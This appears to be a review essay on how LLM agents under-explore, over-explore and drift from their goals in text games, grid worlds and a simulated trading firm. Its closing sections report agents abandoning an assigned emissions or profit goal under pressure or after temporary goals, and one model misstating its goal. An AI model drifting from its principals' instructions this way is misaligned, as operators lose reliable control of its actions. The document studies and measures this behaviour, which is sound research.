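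This result counts against any claim that reasoning itself suppresses exploration, because the task was entirely exploration and the models trained to reason at length did better than the others. Those models also differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused their lead. Their lead does fit with how DeepSeek-R1 used its reasoning. Pan and colleagues sorted the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote before each of their first 150 choices. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly moved between possible pairs and its record of past attempts, so much of its reasoning was about feedback it had already received. GPT-4o went almost straight to a choice.

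Knowledge of the game may also have helped, since Little Alchemy 2 is published and o1 could have learned some of its recipes in training. The crafting game in *Connect the Dots* (2026) would help to test this, because its element names have no real-world meaning and its prompt includes an instruction not to guess recipes from them.

### Trying what is new and making what is useful

A player of Little Alchemy 2 might choose an element for two reasons. One is uncertainty: the player has rarely used the element and doesn't know what it can do. Pan and colleagues measure this by

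U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how many of them used the element. At any point in the game, an unused element has three times the uncertainty of one the player has used eight times.

The other reason is empowerment, which here means how many further discoveries something opens up. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of combining A and B is

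E(A, B) = P(the pair works) × Σᵢ P(result is i) · E(i),

where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. Suppose one pair has a 30% chance of producing "human" and another has a 90% chance of producing "alien". If the counts 83 and 1 serve as the values of E(i), the first pair scores 24.9 and the second 0.9. A player who wants many discoveries should try the pair that will probably fail.

Pan and colleagues took the starting values for empowerment from a neural network in an earlier study of human players. They then raised an element's value after a successful new combination and lowered it slightly after a failure. They used these values to estimate how strongly each motive predicted a player's choices. Empowerment had almost no influence on most models' choices and significantly more on people's. Its influence was strongest for o1, which also gave the most weight to uncertainty.

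Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led the older models to try more new pairs. Most of these pairs produced nothing, and the weight on empowerment did not change. So besides trying too few new pairs, the older models were poor at judging which ones would be useful.

Pan and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o to check its past attempts and to favour elements that could allow new combinations. It then found 43 elements on average, about as many as people did. They report that the improvement was not statistically significant and conclude that better prompts are not enough. But they ran each of their main settings only five times, and a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance with so few runs.

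### What the internal layers can show

To find out whether a model ignores empowerment because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use it, Pan and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 3.1 70B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a set of features, few of which should be active at once. They then looked for the features that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

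The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment, hence "too fast" in their paper's title.

The correlations suggest that the model represents empowerment, but they don't show that it decides in layer 1. The model produces its choice only after all 80 layers, so layer 72 can still affect it. A feature in layer 1 could also predict the choice simply because both depend on how often the model has used an element. When Pan and colleagues set the empowerment feature to zero, the small influence of empowerment on the model's choices fell further, which suggests that the information arrived in time to affect them at least a little.

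Their other interventions are harder to interpret. Removing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that feature must do more than track uncertainty. Strengthening the empowerment feature didn't improve play. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of choices was in layer 15, between the best matches for uncertainty (layer 7) and empowerment (layer 22). This is weaker evidence that the model decides very early.

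Pan and colleagues didn't analyse the layers of a reasoning model, so their evidence can't explain why o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did better. One possible explanation is that a written trace lets early layers use results that were computed in late ones. Once a model has written that "human" would open many combinations, every layer can use that sentence when the model processes the words that follow.

### Can models explore when told to?

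A player can do badly at Little Alchemy 2 by searching poorly or by not knowing which elements are likely to combine. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) used environments where such knowledge hardly helps. In its Treasure Rooms environment, balls worth 1 to 10 points lie at random in a grid of rooms. The agent plays the same map repeatedly, keeps a record of what it has seen, and can collect up to three balls each time. Its instructions are to explore and gather information about the balls.

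The points an agent collects are a poor measure of how well it explores, since it may have to pass up a ball to look into another room. Grams and colleagues therefore split the points it misses into two parts:

exploration gap = R* − R_σ

exploitation gap = R_σ − R

R* is the best possible score on the map, R_σ is the score a perfect planner could get from what the agent has seen, and R is the agent's actual score. Suppose the best score is 27, and the agent has seen balls worth 10, 5, 3 and 1 but collected only the 5 and the 1, for 6 points. A perfect planner could get 18, so the exploration gap (R* − R_σ) is 9 and the exploitation gap (R_σ − R) is 12. If the agent then finds a ball worth 9 that the planner could collect along with the 10 and the 5, the exploration gap drops to 3, even if the agent picks up nothing more.

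| Agent in Treasure Rooms | Final exploration gap, as a share of the best score | Share of the map explored |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 54% |
| Random moves | 0.32 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 39% |

Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with clearly smaller gaps than an agent that moved at random, and Gemini explored slightly less of the map than the random agent. GPT-4o's gap averaged 0.35 over all the rounds, compared with 0.49 for the random agent. GPT-4o therefore learned more at first, but its progress slowed and the random agent caught up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 10% of its best R_σ after 12% of its steps, while the random agent took 51%. The models also kept returning to the same rooms, especially those where they had found valuable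 balls early on.

Grams and colleagues then told the agents to look for anything new, without mentioning the balls. On one map, Mistral 7B still ended with a gap of 57% and Gemma 2 9B with a gap of 26%. Stronger models didn't explore the whole map either, so telling these 2024 models to explore was not enough.

Agents may explore too little partly because they lose track of where they have been and revisit rooms without preferring to. They made more invalid moves and misread their own history as it grew longer, and they explored a smaller share of larger maps. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had smaller exploration gaps. o1-mini's strong result is another case of a reasoning model exploring well, though it was the only reasoning model in the study.

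### Measuring how much an agent discovers

Ye and colleagues measure exploration by coverage. A program reads the game's internal state and lists M checkpoints, which are facts that a competent explorer should discover. They include places to visit, objects to find and actions that work on those objects. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or ECC, is the share that the agent has reached, observed or otherwise verified:

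ECC = (checkpoints covered) / M

The first invented game has four boxes and one locked door. A simple list for it might have 13 checkpoints: the study and the cellar (2), the boxes and the key (5), and the actions of opening each box, taking the key and unlocking the door (6). The agent in that run visited both rooms, found the key in the second box it opened and unlocked the door. It covered 2 rooms, 3 objects and 4 actions, so its ECC was 9/13, or 69%. Opening the green and white boxes too would have raised its ECC to 100%, but would only have delayed it. High coverage therefore shows that an agent explored thoroughly, but not necessarily that the exploration was useful.

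Ye and colleagues placed agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft with no task and up to 100 steps. A detailed prompt told the agents to explore and to test actions instead of assuming what the actions do. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints on average and GPT-4.1 about 49%. Three small open models covered between 22% and 31%.

Training two of the small models on task reward alone lowered their average coverage, from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. Much of the loss came from stopping early. Qwen2.5-7B explored ScienceWorld for an average of 63 steps before this training and 7 after. One agent trained this way ended its session in an ALFWorld bedroom after a single observation, although it wrote in its closing summary that it still needed to explore.

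This may show only that the training left the agents unprepared for a session without a task. Evidence from ordinary tasks is more relevant. In failed runs, the agent trained on task reward repeated actions 63.4% of the time and recovered from none of its errors. An agent also trained on exploration repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of its errors. The comparison is rough, since the two agents may have failed on different tasks.

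### Why task reward doesn't teach exploration

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a ScienceWorld task in which the agent has to turn on a red light bulb that is not in view. Its training with GRPO stalled because it explored too little to find the bulb. GRPO scores each attempt i relative to the other attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

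Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the agent makes eight attempts and never finds the bulb, every reward is 0 and so is every Aᵢ. Training then doesn't favor an attempt that searched five rooms over one that searched none.

Ye and colleagues address this by using ECC as the reward in some training sessions, so that one failed search can score higher than another. Their agent had one session of pure exploration for every five attempts at a task. After training, the agent follows their explore-then-act procedure. It first explores for a fixed number of steps without knowing its task, then writes a summary of what it learned. The harness adds this summary to the prompt when the task begins.

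| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success when it starts the task at once | Success when it explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration reward only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

On average over the three environments, exploring first helped only the agents that had trained to explore. Training to explore and then exploring before the task gave a combined gain of 5.6 points over training on task reward, with 3.3 from the training and 2.3 from the exploration phase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the combined gain was 4.7 points. These gains are modest, and the exploration phase used extra steps that agents starting the task at once did not get.

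Exploring briefly can be worse than not exploring at all. When Ye and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3-4B the notes from only 10 steps of exploration, its success rate fell, regardless of which trained agent had explored. Incomplete notes may be another source of false beliefs for an agent.

Exploration should be most valuable when the environment differs from what the agent expects. Ye and colleagues tested this by moving objects in ALFWorld, changing what an agent must do before it can use them, and adding similar objects as distractions. The agent trained only on task reward did much worse under these changes. Performance fell least for the agent that had trained on both rewards and explored first.

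Both parts of the method have practical limits. Computing the reward requires the environment's internal state, which a training simulator can provide but a live website usually can't. Ye and colleagues also note that many real environments are too large to explore fully in advance.

### Ability and incentive

An agent that explores too little may be unable to explore well, or it may have no incentive to. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running the same agent with and without an instruction to explore. If it explores well when instructed, it has the ability. Most of the 2024 models in Treasure Rooms did not explore well even when instructed. Claude Opus 4.5 covered nearly 90% of its checkpoints when asked to explore, so it has the ability, at least in these fairly small environments. Ye and colleagues did not report how much it explores during an ordinary task.

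Stopping early isn't necessarily a mistake when nothing rewards exploration. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), models and 175 people chose which of six potions to try to brew in each of 144 rounds. People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept brewing one potion they had worked out or performed surprisingly badly. A player who repeats a known recipe succeeds every time and does badly only on a final test that the human players didn't know was coming. Asking three of the models to reason step by step helped only a little. Reasoning may help an agent search for something it is trying to find without prompting it to explore when it has no such goal.

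Even the newest models don't always explore when it would help. In *Learn2Play Bench*, agents played each game five or ten times and could have used early rounds to experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average peak score of the models, at 80.1, and GPT-6 Astra reached 76.2. The top human result was 84.3, and the top five people averaged 75.1. Li and colleagues selected the top human players by the same peak score, which favours the humans in this comparison. They found that agents sometimes kept repeating a partly successful strategy instead of testing alternatives, and that people tried more varied strategies.

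Agents sometimes fail because they don't notice that they are missing anything, rather than because they search poorly or lack an incentive to explore. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested agents in Minecraft on tasks that required them to discover how something works and then apply it. The best models succeeded only 26% of the time. Most models struggled most to apply what they had learned, but for frontier models the bottleneck was increasingly identifying what they didn't know. Telling an agent to investigate gaps in its knowledge helps little if it can't identify them.

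## Exploring too much

An agent can also over-explore by continuing to search when it already knows enough to finish its task. The information it can still expect to find is then worth less than the steps it takes to find it. Over-exploration is less well documented than premature exploitation, and there is hardly any systematic evidence of it. Several studies count wasted steps, but they mostly count repetition, and an agent that repeats itself may be learning too little.

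### Three ways to waste a step

In the first invented game, an agent has to leave a house, and the key is in the blue one of four boxes. The agent could waste steps there in three ways:

| Behaviour | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Searching on after the goal is within reach | With the key in hand, it opens the green and white boxes. | Something new that it no longer needs |
| Revisiting places that yield nothing new | It opens the empty red box again. | Nothing |
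| Gathering facts that do not matter | Before it has found the key, it examines the carpet. | Something new that it never needed |

An agent that keeps searching after finding what it needs only has to notice that it has found it. An agent that keeps opening the red box is worse off because it may run out of steps before it finds the key. Revisiting can therefore be a sign of too little exploration, and so can backtracking by agents that replan at every step. Irrelevant facts are the hardest to identify because someone has to decide what the task requires.

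Each of these actions could also be sensible. If the cellar is dark, an agent with the key might open the green box to look for a lamp. If a caretaker moves the key every minute, it makes sense to check the red box again. Whether a step was wasted depends on what the agent knew at the time, so a comparison with the shortest solution can be misleading.

### When another check pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its current answer is right with probability p. If it answers now, it can expect p. If it first makes a check that costs c and settles the question completely, it can expect 1 − c. The check pays when

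1 − p > c.

If checking carries a penalty of 0.02, an agent that is 90% confident should check, because the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty. At 99% confidence the gain is only 0.01, so the agent should answer. The two options are equally good at 98%.

Many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not what the right answer is. If the agent would then find the right answer only half the time, the gain from checking at 90% confidence falls to 0.05, and the break-even point drops to 96%.

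The rule also depends on accurate confidence. An agent that is right 99% of the time but only 90% confident will keep making checks that use 0.02 and gain 0.01. Forgetting makes this worse. If an agent forgets the result of each check, its confidence drops back to 90% and another check looks worthwhile every time, although only the first one gained anything. After five checks the agent has used 0.10, the entire gain from the first.

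A harness can stop an agent that seems to be wasting steps, but it may stop the agent too soon. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) measures both effects in simulated physical environments. One measure counts redundant steps, and the other is the progress lost by stopping:

PD = max(PR_ref − PR_exit, 0)

PR_ref is the agent's progress through its subgoals when it runs to the end, and PR_exit is its progress when it can exit early. In the paper's example, an agent exits three steps too soon with 75% of the work done, losing 25 percentage points of progress on a task it would otherwise have completed.

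### Counting errors on a grid

A success rate doesn't show which of an agent's moves were mistakes. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to identify moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, without assuming that any single strategy is correct.

Their agent walks up, down, left or right on a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. On each cell, the environment lists the directions in which the agent can move, which reveals that there are neighbouring cells in those directions. The paper calls these cells unobserved until the agent enters them.

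Some cells contain tasks, and a hidden graph determines which tasks have to come first. To complete a task, the agent must stand on its cell after completing its prerequisites, so an agent that arrives too early has to come back. When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the tasks directly before and after it in the graph, but not their locations. The run succeeds when the agent completes the goal task. Task names are random codes such as D7UX, so a model can't guess the order from general knowledge.

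A task is pending if the agent has found it and has met its prerequisites but still has to return to it. At every step, the pending tasks and the unobserved cells determine a target set, the cells worth heading for:

| Situation | Target set | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | The unobserved cells | Exploration |
| The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are pending, and no unobserved cells remain | The cells of the pending tasks | Exploitation |
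| Other tasks are pending, and unobserved cells remain | Both groups of cells | Counts as both |

The metric then applies these rules in order:

1. Entering an unobserved cell or completing a pending task is progress and never an error.
2. A move that brings the agent no closer to any target is an error.
3. If there is only one target, a move towards it is correct.
4. If there are several targets, a move towards one of them is an error only if it raises the stale score.

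The last rule is necessary because an agent with targets on both sides could walk back and forth forever, and every move would bring it closer to one of them. The stale score is

S = c + e + n,

and it covers only the moves since the agent last made progress. The first term, c, is the number of connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of cells it has visited, plus 1. This equals the number of separate loops in its path. For each connection, e adds every use beyond the second. For each cell, n adds every visit beyond the second. The allowance of two lets an agent look down a dead end and come back without penalty.

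Suppose A and B are neighbouring cells in a corridor, with an unobserved cell beyond each end. The agent has just completed a task at A and walks A-B-A-B-A.

| Move | Uses of the connection | Visits to A | Visits to B | c | e | n | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B to A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
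| A to B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B to A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The agent may change course once without it counting as an error. The third and fourth moves are errors because each raises the stale score. Each counts as one error, even though the last move raises the score by two.

The first rule limits what the metric can detect. Under the formula, entering an unobserved cell is never an error, even when the goal is pending and the agent should go straight to it. Only detours through known cells count as errors. An agent can also map the entire grid before returning to a pending task, because exploring and returning both count as correct while unobserved cells remain. The metric therefore detects revisits and aimless moves well, but it largely misses unnecessary exploration of new cells.

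### Thirteen models on the grid

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They ran each prompt on nine types of map with three random seeds, and the best models reached the goal every time. Exploration error predicted success very well, with an R² of 0.947 for a linear fit between its logarithm and the success rate. Exploitation error predicted almost nothing (R² = 0.006).

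The task is designed to reward discovery, which limits what this correlation shows. An agent can't complete the goal until it has found the necessary tasks on the map, so a model that explores badly is bound to fail. The same model may make few exploitation errors because it rarely discovers anything to exploit. Failure could also raise the exploration error, since a failed run continues until the agent runs out of moves, while a successful one ends at the goal. In a game like TextCraft, which leaves little to discover, exploration error might be a much weaker predictor of failure.

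Meaningful task names changed the results too. On four maps based on cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time with random codes and 45% with names such as "Tomato Pasta", and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with either, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 with the names. General knowledge about cooking helped GPT-4.1 search but seems to have misled Gemini.

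Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every run. They explored about equally in the first half of a run, but Gemini explored more in the second half. In one example with two equally long routes to a target, Claude kept to cells it had already visited, while Gemini went through new ones.

Gemini didn't explore too much in that example, because visiting the new cells didn't lengthen its route. Earlier in a run, those cells might even have revealed a useful task. Gemini would be exploring too much only if its habit of visiting new cells led it to take longer routes, and we can't tell from a success rate of 100% whether it did.

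### Training that starts with long runs

Training can encourage wasteful behaviour if it gives an agent many steps before the agent knows how to use them. In AgentGym-RL, Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of 10 turns per run, the agent improved quickly, but its performance soon collapsed. With a limit of 5 turns, training was stable but performance levelled off.

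They attribute the collapse to highly variable results, difficulty working out which actions deserved credit, and the agent learning habits that succeeded by accident. All three problems get worse with longer runs. As with the web agents, rewarding a long successful run can also reinforce its pointless searches.

Their solution, ScalingInter-RL, lengthens runs in stages, as TTI does for web agents. It adds turns after a fixed number of training steps. The agent first learns to solve easy tasks with few actions. By the time it gets more turns, it has some useful habits, and it can use the extra turns to go back or try another route. On the search task, this method avoided the collapse and ended higher than training with either fixed limit.

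| Environment | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Trained without stages | Trained in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| Question answering with search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |

Agents trained in stages scored higher than those trained without stages in all five environments, but most of the gain over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning itself. On WebArena, staging apparently added only two tasks out of 50. On TextCraft, it added 2 points, but the paper's scores for what seems to be the same agent trained without stages differ by 6 points (89 in one place and 83 in another).

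The paper shows the collapse only for the search task and doesn't measure how many of the agent's searches were unnecessary. The result is therefore good evidence that long runs can destabilise early training, but weaker evidence that over-exploration is the reason. More turns weren't harmful in general, since all the models Xi and colleagues tested did better when they raised the turn limit at test time.

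Their selected failures also include both too much exploration and too little. On the web, a trained agent reached the right page but kept clicking, hovering and scrolling without extracting the information it needed. In a ScienceWorld task that required comparing several animals, a trained agent stopped after looking at a chameleon egg.

### Wasted actions in ALFWorld

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, measured revisits in ALFWorld and tested a way to reduce them. They trained two agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on the same games with the same settings. One received only the usual reward. The other also lost 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation was identical to an earlier one in the same run. The table shows how the two agents did in unseen homes after 100 training steps.

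| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a location already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Different locations visited per run | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Runs in which the agent saw the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The agent that revisited fewer places saw more of the home and found the target more often. So the other agent moved more but explored too little. Dupty and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

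An agent can get a repeated observation without repeating a search. ALFWorld returns the same message for every failed command, so any failure after the first counts as a repeat. An agent may also have good reason to return to a place, such as to put an object down there. Setting the penalty at 1/10 of the success reward made training unstable, and setting it at 1/100 had no clear effect.

The penalty doesn't discourage continued searching or gathering irrelevant facts, because both produce new observations. After full training, the penalised agent completed 95.3% of its tasks in familiar homes. In its few failed runs, 27% of the observations were repeats, compared with 72% in the failures of an agent trained with another method, GiGPO. The penalised agent kept seeing new things until it ran out of steps. It may have explored too much, or the target may have been hard to find.

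Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, came closer to separating the kinds of waste. They judged each action by what the agent knew before taking it and sorted redundant actions into five categories. Re-observation means gathering facts the agent has already seen. Unnecessary search means exploring further after the agent knows where the target is. The other three are retrying a failed action without fixing the cause, repeating an action that has already worked, and making changes that don't help.

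These categories separate revisiting from continuing to search after finding the target, but they don't cover irrelevant facts gathered while the target is still missing. The paper's definitions also conflict. Under one, a redundant action reveals nothing new, yet an agent that opens more drawers after finding its target learns what they contain.

Ding and colleagues compared an untrained Qwen3-8B, which had its full history in context, with two agents trained on the games. PABU keeps a written summary of its progress, and LAMB, their own system, stores its memory as a fixed set of vectors. In ALFWorld, 16.4% of LAMB's actions were redundant, compared with 34.1% of PABU's and at least 49% of the untrained model's. In Crafter, the rates were 0.9% for LAMB and 17.0% for PABU. In ScienceWorld, PABU had a lower rate than LAMB, 4.7% against 9.5%, but completed fewer tasks.

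In ALFWorld, 20.1% of all PABU's actions were retries of failed actions, and most of its waste was not exploration. LAMB's redundant actions all came from re-observation and unnecessary search, mostly re-observation. This suggests that unnecessary search is a fairly small problem for LAMB, though the paper doesn't explain who or what classified the actions.

LAMB's lower redundancy did not make its runs shorter. With a limit of 50 steps, LAMB averaged 13.9 steps per task in ALFWorld, compared with 13.2 for PABU. Either LAMB took more steps that counted as useful, or the labels miss some of its redundant steps.

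There seem to be no comparable counts for TextWorld or TextCraft. The ALFWorld counts come from small models, and Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to have fewer such failures. Ding and colleagues tested three newer commercial models but reported only their success rates. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, finished 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, so it can't have wasted very many steps there.

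### Do false beliefs cause repeated searches?

An agent that wrongly remembers the red box as unopened has a good reason to open it again. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Park and colleagues, who gave two of their models a summary of the run so far at every step. The summary listed the cells the agent had visited, the unobserved cells it could reach, the tasks it had found and the tasks ready to complete. The agent could have worked all of this out from observations already in its history.

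| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| With the summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| With the summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

With the summary, exploration errors fell by more than 80% for both models, so the agents could have avoided many of them with information they already had. But the summary also used that information to show where the agents could still explore and which tasks were ready. An agent could get these wrong even with a perfect memory. Giving the agent only the list of visited cells would test memory more cleanly.

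PABU's retries also fit the explanation. Ding and colleagues argue that a written summary tends to record that the agent tried something but not whether it failed or why. In a separate test, they had Qwen3-8B read an agent's memory eight updates after an observation and pick that observation out of four candidates. With PABU's summary, it chose correctly 33% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

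Other results from the same study count against it. In a recall test, Qwen3-8B picked the right observation every time when it could read the full history. But when it played ALFWorld with its full history in context, about half of its actions were redundant. Apparently, the model could find the information when asked but often didn't use it when choosing an action. However, the recall test was easier because it offered four candidates and covered only a short stretch, while the untrained model's runs averaged 41 steps.

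A better memory also did not prevent agents from looking again at things they had already seen. LAMB's memory retained nearly everything in these tests, but LAMB did this slightly more often than PABU.

Repetition may also be a habit of the model. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes similar repetition when models search for a solution within their own reasoning. It suggests that models keep no explicit list of the states they have visited, have no built-in penalty for duplicates, and mostly detect repetition in recent text. Dupty and colleagues' penalty fits this view because it reduced revisits without giving the agent a better record of its search. But their prompt included only the most recent observations and actions, so lost information may still have caused some of the remaining revisits.

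False beliefs therefore probably cause some repeated searches, but nobody has shown how many. None of these studies asked an agent what it believed about a place just before it searched there again. A better memory would not help an agent that could answer correctly but searched again anyway.

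## How agents lose their goal in long runs

Goal drift is a departure over time from the goal in an agent's instructions. Forgetting an observation can look like drift. For example, an agent that has to leave a house may keep opening the same empty box because it has forgotten that the box was empty, even though it still remembers its goal. The most detailed measurements of drift come from a simulated trading firm, where agents were prone to drift after long stretches spent on a different goal. The content of those stretches seems to have mattered more than their length. Long reasoning and over-exploration could plausibly cause drift too, but experiments so far don't isolate their effect.

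### Four explanations for one detour

Suppose an agent has to craft a wooden pickaxe, which takes two logs. After 60 steps it has both logs, but it goes to cut down another tree.

| Explanation | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has forgotten its goal | The harness cut the instruction from the context, and the agent now collects whatever is nearby. | It can't name the pickaxe when asked for its goal. It makes one after seeing the instruction again. |
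| The agent has adopted a competing goal | Villagers have complained about the cold, and the agent is collecting firewood. | It gives firewood as its goal, although the instruction is still in its context. Deleting the complaints makes it stop. |
| The agent treats a subgoal as the goal | It needed wood for the pickaxe and now collects wood for its own sake. | It keeps cutting down trees however many logs it has, although nobody has asked for wood. |
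| The agent has the right goal and a false belief | It thinks a pickaxe takes three logs. | It gives the pickaxe as its goal. Showing it the recipe makes it start crafting. |

Agents sometimes state their goal correctly but act otherwise, so asking them about it isn't enough. It is safer to change one thing, such as the messages or the recipe, and watch what the agent does. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to detect during a run because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. An agent can also take detours without drifting, as when it replans too often and switches back and forth between two subgoals of the same task.

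Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to distinguish agents that abandon a plan from agents that follow it but act on the wrong object. The agent played interactive puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, and ordinary code stored its plan outside the model. The agent never abandoned its plan when this store was on, but did at essentially every step when it was off. It never acted on the wrong object in either case.

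However, the agent couldn't see the plan when the store was off, so it could hardly have followed it. It also couldn't act on the wrong object, because code controlled where each action landed. The main result comes from a single game, and only two of the three runs without the store produced a usable score. The agent completed no level in 52 runs. The distinction is useful, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often either failure occurs in ordinary agents.

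### Measuring drift at a trading firm

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive evaluation of goal drift over long runs. Their agent manages a fictional firm's investments in time steps of one quarter. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, sets a "system goal" of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The stocks fall into two groups, so every purchase serves one goal or the other.

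They tried to make the agent drift in two ways:

- Pressure: for 30 steps, the agent receives news about more successful rivals, complaints from stakeholders and unrelated technical questions. None of these messages tells it to change its goal. If it drifts anyway, it starts to see articles that praise the new strategy.
- Goal switching: the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. The agent has to notice when the firm's assets pass a threshold and then return to its system goal. The temporary phase lasts up to 64 steps, and the scores cover the 10 steps after it.

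A further test combines the two by adding pressure towards profit after the temporary phase.

The score for drift through actions compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal:

GD_actions = max(φ_base − φ_run, 0)

φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its system goal. The score for drift through inaction applies only after a temporary phase, when the agent still owns stocks that it should sell:

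GD_inaction = max(ψ_run − ψ_base, 0)

Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that don't fit the system goal. Suppose an agent has to reduce emissions. In the baseline run it puts 90% of its money into low-emission stocks, and high-emission stocks make up 5% of its final portfolio. In the test run these figures are 60% and 25%. Its scores are 0.3 for actions and 0.2 for inaction.

Arike and colleagues set both scores to zero for any run that fits the goal better than its baseline, then average the scores over 20 runs. If one run falls 10 percentage points below its baseline and another rises 10 above, their average score is 0.05, even though the agent's average behaviour hasn't changed. Small positive averages are therefore weak evidence of drift.

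### Which agents drifted

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All of them drifted far more than chance could explain when they were under pressure and the prompt simply stated the goal. Action scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, such as an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands.

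The goal-switching tests always used the forceful prompt and emissions as the system goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly, even in the hardest setting, where its context exceeded 100,000 tokens. Its action score was zero in all 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps on the temporary goal, without any added pressure. But Claude did worse when it had to maximise profit with only the plain prompt, where it was one of the two models that scored above 0.9.

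Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks after the temporary phase but often failed to sell the wrong ones. It may have kept its goal but carried out only part of what the goal required. Arike and colleagues asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini's answers suggest a change of goal more than a mistake about the portfolio. They don't show whether it had made the temporary goal permanent or yielded to the pressure, since the temporary goal and the pressure both favoured profit.

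### Copying patterns from the context

An agent that switches goals has to stop taking actions that already appear dozens of times in its context. Arike and colleagues suspected that agents drift because they copy these earlier actions, and tested this explanation against two others.

The first alternative explanation for the drift was distance, since a longer run puts more text between the system prompt and the agent's next action. To isolate this effect, researchers replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than after a real temporary phase, so length alone explains little of the drift.

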